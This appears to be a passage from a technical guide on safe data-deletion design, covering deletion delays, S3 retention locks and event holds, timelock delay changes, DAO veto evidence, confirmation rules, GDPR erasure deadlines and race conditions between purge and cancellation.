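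A mistaken lock can also be expensive. AWS warns that once the vault's grace period ends, a backup set to be kept forever can never be deleted, and the owner keeps paying for it. People can cancel the lock during the grace period, just as they can cancel a deletion during its delay. If a notice has a 90% chance of arriving and people take two days on average to respond, the earlier formula gives a 70% chance of catching a wrong lock within three days and a 90% chance within 14. An agent shouldn't be able to create a compliance-mode lock.

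The AWS locks end when the AWS account is closed, although AWS keeps the contents of a backup vault for another 90 days. Only a few people should therefore be able to close an account. The locks also don't protect the encryption key. A backup locked for seven years becomes unreadable once KMS deletes its key, and KMS waits at most about a month to do so unless the key has copies in other regions. The key's policy should block deletion for as long as the backup has to last.

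### Holds that end with a delay

S3 also has "legal holds", which protect an object until someone removes them. The same permission lets a user place and remove legal holds, so an agent that can place a hold can also remove it. If the object has no other lock, removing the hold ends its protection immediately.

In September 2026, AWS introduced a safer kind of hold, described in *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026). When someone releases an event hold, S3 keeps the object locked for a further period that the owner has chosen. Owners can restrict who releases these holds and set a minimum length for the further period. AWS suggests using them to allow time to recover from ransomware and accidental deletion.

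An event hold works like a deletion delay whose window starts when someone releases the hold. When the window ends, S3 allows the object to be deleted but doesn't delete it automatically, so a forgotten object stays unless a lifecycle rule removes it.

### Shortening a delay

A deletion delay is effectively only as long as the shortest one the requester can switch to. Any change that shortens the delay should therefore take effect only after the old delay has passed.

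Suppose someone cuts a window from *W*₁ days to *W*₂, and the change takes effect after *C* days. A requester who makes the change first and then schedules a deletion has to wait *C* + *W*₂ days in total. The change gives the requester no advantage if

*C* ≥ *W*₁ − *W*₂.

If a deletion delay can be cut from 30 days to 7 with immediate effect, it protects data for only seven days. Waiting 23 days before applying the cut restores the full 30 days of protection.

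Aztec, a blockchain platform, uses this minimum. Reducing a delay from three days to one takes effect after two days, while an increase takes effect at once. S3's event holds have a similar effect. If an owner cuts the further period from two years to one, that doesn't bring the earliest deletion date any closer.

Shortening a deletion delay is safer if the change must wait out the whole old delay, rather than the difference between the old delay and the new one. OpenZeppelin's timelock software works this way, because a change to the minimum delay must be scheduled like any other operation. Cutting a delay from 30 days to 7 would then take 30 days instead of 23, and reviewers would have as long to notice the change as they have to notice a deletion.

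Lengthening a delay should take effect immediately, so that staff can respond when they suspect an attack, but shortening one should take time. IPOR, a blockchain finance project, follows this principle and requires 14 days' public notice before anyone can lower the minimum delay for its most powerful roles.

Neither shortening nor lengthening the window should change the date of a deletion that is already pending. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes software that fixes an operation's dates when someone schedules it. This stops a requester from bringing the date forward, but staff who lengthen the window during an attack still have to cancel the deletions already in the queue.

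### Does the power to cancel work?

The best available evidence comes from DAOs, some of which let a trusted person or committee veto a proposal after members have approved it. Pahari and colleagues studied the rules of 48 DAOs in detail. For evidence on attacks, they used 28 incidents collected by Feichtinger and colleagues and identified ten in which someone tried to take control by acquiring voting tokens.

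Five of the ten attacks failed, and in each of them a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. In one of the successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, a veto holder could also have cancelled the proposal but didn't.

The paper implies that the other four successful attacks faced no veto holder. If so, attacks failed in five of the six cases with a veto holder and in none of the four without one. If vetoes made no difference, a result this favourable to them would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the sample is too small to show how well vetoes work, since the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 36% to over 99%.

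The selection of cases may also exaggerate the benefit. Pahari and colleagues counted an incident as a governance attack only if different governance rules would have prevented it. DAOs with a veto holder may have had more attentive members, too. Still, the finding probably applies to deletions better than most DAO research does, because cancelling a deletion, like a veto, takes only one authorised party.

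The Yuan Finance attack shows that a veto is useless if nobody uses it. A veto holder has to know about every proposal and recognise the harmful ones in time. Of the 24 DAOs in the study that vote directly on the blockchain, nine allow a proposal to take effect as soon as it passes, and the others wait one to three days. Fifteen of the study's 48 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Compound had nobody who could do so until after its third vote.

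### When a canceller blocks a legitimate deletion

The power to cancel can also do harm. At Venus, another DAO, most votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. This saved the money, but a veto holder could also block a proposal that members were right to approve. OpenZeppelin warns of the same risk in adding people who can cancel operations in its timelock. With deletions, a careless or hijacked canceller could keep personal data that the company has to erase, or make the company pay for storage indefinitely.

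More cancellers catch more mistakes but also block more legitimate deletions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scheduled deletions are wrong. Each canceller independently stops half of the wrong deletions and, by mistake, 2% of the legitimate ones:

| Cancellers | Wrong deletions that go ahead | Legitimate deletions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 95 |

If five parties can cancel a deletion instead of one, they will block about 16 extra legitimate deletions for each additional loss they prevent. The rates behind this figure are invented, but the trade is usually worthwhile for a production database, where blocking a deletion only means storing the data for a few more weeks. For temporary files, one canceller is probably enough.

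A narrow power to cancel limits the damage from mistakes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares emergency powers on blockchains using records of 705 attacks and other exploits. Interventions limited to one account or feature contained incidents at least as well as those that stopped a whole service or network, and were slightly faster at the median. Stopping a theft differs from cancelling a deletion, but the result gives little reason to require a canceller to freeze all of a company's deletions when only one agent is misbehaving.

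The requester should also be able to appeal a cancellation. A second person can review the appeal within a few days, while the data stays recoverable. If the deletion is legally required, the appeal should go to whoever is responsible for privacy, and the request should show the deadline.

The requester shouldn't be able to remove a canceller during the window. A draft technical standard, *ERC-XXXX Time-Delayed Access Control*, would delay both granting and removing powerful roles on a blockchain. A deletion system could likewise delay a canceller's removal for longer than the longest pending deletion. If someone has hijacked the canceller's account, staff may need to shut it out immediately. They can do so safely if the system requires them to name a replacement first.

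### Completion by default or a second confirmation

KMS and Azure Key Vault complete deletions by default. The OpenZeppelin timelock described in the API reference, which runs on the Sui blockchain, instead requires somebody to carry out the operation within a grace period after the delay ends. If nobody does, the operation expires, and the only option left is to cancel it.

If deletions require confirmation, the data survives when reviewers are overloaded or never receive the notice. The earlier burst of 1,000 deletions shows how much this matters. The table assumes that reviewers can check 20 deletions a day, and that they wrongly approve 35% of harmful deletions and wrongly refuse 6% of legitimate ones. These error rates are roughly those in Yan's experiment. Unconfirmed requests expire at the end of the window.

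| Window and rule | Chance of losing a wrongly scheduled resource | Legitimate deletions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, completion by default | 91% | 99% |
| 7 days, confirmation required | 5% | 13% |
| 30 days, completion by default | 61% | 96% |
| 30 days, confirmation required | 21% | 56% |

Confirmation prevents most of the losses but leaves most of the legitimate work undone in a 7-day window. A longer window makes confirmation less safe in this example, because reviewers reach more of the harmful deletions and wrongly approve some. Tired reviewers might also approve the whole backlog without reading it, which would remove most of the protection.

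Two of the 48 DAOs, Lido and Frax, let some proposals pass by default unless enough members vote against them. Pahari and colleagues explain that only a trusted authority should be able to start such a vote, because otherwise an attacker could exhaust members by making them repeatedly vote down harmful proposals. The same reasoning suggests that deletions requested by trained staff can complete by default, but an agent's requests to delete anything important should need confirmation.

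Someone other than the requester has to confirm the deletion, because a mistaken agent would probably confirm its own request. That person also needs to see the resource's current state, not its state when the agent scheduled the deletion.

### Forgotten data and legal deadlines

If a deletion needs confirmation and nobody responds, the data stays and the owner keeps paying to store it. Suppose a company schedules 10 terabytes for deletion every month and a quarter of the requests get no answer. After three years, it is storing 90 terabytes that somebody wanted to delete. AWS describes a similar trade-off for retention dates. If the date is too early, someone may delete a record that is still needed, and if it is too late, the owner pays to store the record for longer than required.

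Money may be the smaller problem when the data is about people. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights. According to *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations handled erasure, and many fell short.

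Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company one month to answer an erasure request. The company can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it has to explain the extension within the first month. A long deletion window is probably not a valid reason for an extension, because it doesn't make requests complex or numerous. Data that an administrator can still restore has probably not been erased.

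The window therefore has to fit within the month, along with the company's other work on the request. If staff take five days to check a request and find the data, and the purge can run a day late, about 24 days remain for the window. KMS's default of 30 days is too long if the company erases personal data by destroying its encryption key, but the 22-day minimum in AWS's example just fits. An Azure vault with purge protection and the default 90-day period doesn't fit, and nobody can shorten the period once the vault exists.

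Retention locks create the same conflict. A company shouldn't put personal data under a compliance-mode lock for longer than it can justify, because nobody can carry out a valid erasure request until the lock expires. The GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure, such as when another law requires the company to keep the data. For locked backups, it can help to encrypt each person's records under a separate key, since destroying that key makes only that person's data unreadable.

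For legal erasure, a trained person should check the request at the start, and the deletion should then complete by default after a short window. For a production database or the last copy of any data, the system should require confirmation and keep the data if nobody answers. To limit the cost of forgotten data, it can send the owner a monthly list of unconfirmed deletions, showing the storage cost of the data in each.

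### Cancelling at the last moment

Suppose a purge is due at 09:00, and an administrator clicks "cancel" two seconds earlier. The request takes three seconds to arrive. A badly designed system could confirm the cancellation while another part of it is already destroying the data.

To fix this, the purge and the cancellation should both update the same status record. Before it destroys anything, the purge has to change the status from "pending" to "purging" in a single step, which fails if the status is no longer "pending". A cancellation changes the status to "cancelled", likewise only if it is still "pending". Only one can succeed, and the other returns a clear error.

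People also need a margin between the stated deadline and the purge. The provider can give 09:00 as the deadline, start the purge at 10:00, and accept any cancellation that arrives in between. KMS may delete a key up to 24 hours after the scheduled time, but AWS doesn't promise that anyone can still cancel during those hours, so owners can't rely on them as a margin.

If the system can't determine whether the cancellation or the purge came first, the cancellation should take precedence, because a wrong purge is permanent and a wrong cancellation only delays the deletion by another window. OpenZeppelin's timelock similarly lets people cancel an operation after its delay has ended, as long as nobody has carried it out.

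### Copies that update at different times

Like other large services, KMS keeps copies of its records in several places, and a change can take a short time to reach all of them. If a purge reads an outdated copy of the status record, it may miss a cancellation that the administrator has already seen confirmed.

The margin has to be longer than the slowest update plus any difference between the servers' clocks. If updates take up to 15 minutes and the clocks differ by up to one minute, the margin must be more than 16 minutes, and an hour leaves room for unusually slow updates. But many systems don't guarantee a maximum update time, so the purge should also read the main status record instead of a copy, and wait if it can't reach that record.

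### Changes after the review

A resource can change after a reviewer has approved its deletion. AWS's condition on a key's last use doesn't detect such changes, because KMS checks it when someone requests the deletion, not when the waiting period ends. AWS warns owners not to rely on the condition alone and recommends disabling a key first and watching the log for failed attempts to use it.

The condition does handle missing history safely. If KMS has no record of a key's use, it counts the days from the start of tracking or from the key's creation, whichever is later. In regions where tracking began on 23 April 2026, a policy that requires a year without use will block every key deletion until late April 2027. This may inconvenience owners, but it can't cause a loss.

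OpenZeppelin's timelock calculates each operation's identifier from its exact contents, so nobody can substitute a different operation under an existing approval. A deletion system can calculate an identifier from its list of resources in the same way. This doesn't detect new data in a database that is already on the list, so the system also needs to recheck the database's size, last change, dependent services and holds before purging it.

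The earlier advice was to restart the window if anything has been added. For a busy resource, this can postpone the deletion almost indefinitely. If changes come at random, *v* days apart on average, and each one restarts the window, the average time until the purge is

*v*(e^(*W*/*v*) − 1).

If each change restarts the window and changes come every 10 days on average, a 7-day window takes about 10 days to complete, but a 30-day window takes about 191. The system can avoid this by blocking changes while the deletion is pending, as KMS does when it disables a key. If the resource has to stay in use, the system should place a hold on it after the second restart and ask the owner whether to delete it.

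On the last day of a Lido vote, members can vote only against a proposal. A deletion system could treat large batches similarly and accept cancellations but no additions on the last day of the window, so that reviewers aren't checking a list that is still growing.

The fresh check has to come after the margin, as part of the step that changes the status to "purging". If the system checks at 09:00 and purges at 10:00, a service that connects to the database at 09:30 loses its data even though the check worked correctly.
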